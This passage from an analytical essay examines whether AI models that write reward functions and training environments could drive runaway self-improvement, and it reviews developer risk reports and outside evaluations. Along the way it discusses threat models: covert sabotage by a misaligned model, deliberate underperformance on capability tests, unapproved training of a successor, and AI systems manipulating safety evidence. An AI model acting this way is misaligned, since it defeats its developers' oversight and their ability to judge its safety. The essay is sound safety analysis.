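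OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The 16.2-point rise therefore shows that the newer model is better at this mixture of tasks, but not which skills improved. The total could also hide the gap that matters here, between writing training signal and directing research. If the two had equal weight, a model that scored 90% on the first and 26% on the second would have the same average, 58%, as one that scored 58% on both.

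None of OpenAI's separate research tests for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, measures how well the model writes training signal.

Earlier Anthropic system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, included a task in which Claude trained a simulated robot. This kind of task can involve writing a reward, but the robot's movement score also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. An evaluator would have to keep everything else fixed to isolate the reward's effect, as Eureka did.

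Anthropic has also relied on staff surveys. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, although Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. The poll measures general usefulness, and Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey, used in the February Risk Report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

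Outsiders have had little chance to check these assessments. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement.

### Limited ability as a reason for low risk

METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report, and both accept that the risk was low. They concern different dangers.

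The October review covers the risk that a misaligned model might use a position of trust to sabotage its developer's work or cause other serious harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on this risk by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then makes claims about the models' aims and Anthropic's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

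Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, but Anthropic did not redact any of the review.

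A safety case that relies on a model's limited ability becomes weaker with each stronger model, unless the safeguards improve at the same time. Under Anthropic's policy, an early safety case can rely heavily on limited capability while the risk is merely plausible, but later ones should draw on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's aims.

Being unable to sabotage covertly is also different from being unable to improve training signal. A model that Anthropic has asked to build environments works in the open and needs no covert capability. Even if the October review is entirely right about covert sabotage, that doesn't show that the same model can't greatly improve its successor.

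In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These views are compatible because a warning threshold is set so that models cross it well before a catastrophe becomes likely. But if the models had crossed it, an inability argument could no longer rely on their being below the threshold, and the case for low risk would need other grounds.

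### An inability argument that covers training signal

The original argument was that runaway self-improvement requires a model that can automate AI research, and the present model cannot. To cover the uneven model as well, a developer needs a second argument:

1. Runaway self-improvement through training signal needs signal that greatly improves the successor, gains that don't level off, and people or systems that supply compute and start each training run.
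2. At least one of these is missing.
3. So the model cannot cause runaway self-improvement through training signal.

The developer only has to show that one of the conditions is missing, which makes this argument more flexible than the original. Each condition involves different evidence and different main difficulties.

#### The model cannot write signal that improves a successor much

The most direct evidence would be a measurement of M close to 1 from the matched training runs described earlier. Those runs need equal human hours because much of an author model's advantage is that it can write far more tasks than people can. Academic researchers can run this comparison on small models, but only the company can run it at the scale of its best models.

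Public evidence on programming already counts against this premise. In self-play SWE-RL, a model improved more from training on bugs it had planted itself than from training on human-made tasks, and DeepSeek attributed nearly all the gains in V4.1-Flash's later training to synthetic data and environments. A developer could fairly reply that people supplied the codebases, the rules for rejecting bad tasks and the choice of which skill to train, so the model working alone would have achieved much less. But that doesn't support the premise when the company intends to keep supplying these things.

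A low measured M could also mislead if the model underperformed on purpose. The usual remedy is to train the model to do well on the test before concluding that it can't. Here, that would mean rewarding it for creating tasks that teach a trainee more, as DeepSeek's rewards for difficult and correct tasks partly do. This training would give the model practice at the skill the developer hopes it lacks, so the developer should train and test a separate copy and not use that copy afterward.

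#### The gains level off

Swap tests across several generations of author models would provide evidence here by showing whether the newer authors' advantage shrinks. This means estimating r in the earlier model of repeated rounds, where r is the size of each gain relative to the one before.

The developer has to show that the total gain, g/(1 − r), stays within a safe limit, not just that r is below 1. Small errors in r have a large effect on this total. Suppose the first round's gain, g, is one doubling of effective compute and the measurements put r between 0.4 and 0.8. The total could be anywhere from 1.7 doublings (about a threefold increase) to 5 doublings (a 32-fold increase).

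Bottlenecks are the best reason to expect gains to level off. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that faster coding helps only up to a point if other work limits progress. If coding took half of researchers' time and every result needed a fixed amount of other work, instant coding would at most double their output. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept these assumptions. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which suggests either that other work limits output less strictly or that much of the extra code adds little.

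METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, found none that would prevent further acceleration and saw no strongly diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can see only the conclusion. Anthropic considers it possible but unlikely that progress will flatten because of limits on compute, energy or what training can teach.

The doubled pace doesn't refute this premise, because if AI assistance doubles the pace once and the pace then stays constant, progress is fast but doesn't keep accelerating. METR or Anthropic would need to check whether each new model adds more to the pace than the last to distinguish this from the start of a runaway process. 赵志民 also treats such growing contributions as the decisive step and finds too little public evidence that any system has reached it.

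#### People supply the compute and the approval

For this premise, it matters whether the author model has permission.

| | Trusted author | Model acting without permission |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Writes the training signal it was asked for | Tries to train a successor that nobody approved |
| Who supplies the compute | The company | The model would have to obtain it |
| What could stop the process | People who refuse, delay or change a training run | Access controls, monitoring and the model's own limits |
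| Main difficulty for the developer | People may approve every round | The controls may be weaker than they appear |

For a model acting without permission, the premise is fairly strong. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, and being good at writing training tasks doesn't give a model access to it. The relevant evidence is the company's access rules, its logs and how its monitoring performs in tests. The company holds nearly all of this evidence, and outside reviewers see only what it chooses to show them. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its August report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the premise.

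When people trust the model that writes the reward functions and training environments, they supply the compute because they want the better model that results. Each round would look like a success, with higher scores and no broken rules, and a company with competitors has strong reason to approve the next. Requiring approval therefore slows the process only if someone is willing to refuse.

Approval still gives people a chance to examine each successor before it writes reward functions or training environments. But the safety argument then depends on people noticing a problem and acting on it, and no longer on the model lacking a capability. Clymer and colleagues class this as a control argument, which requires evidence about the quality of the checks.

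Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems used widely inside AI companies could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models' behavior. But when AI systems do much of the checking, errors or bad aims in the model that wrote the training material may also affect the model that checks it. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI can automate research, because AI systems may by then have manipulated much of the key evidence. A model with uneven skills could warrant the same caution earlier, since it would already be writing its successor's training material before it reached the skill thresholds.
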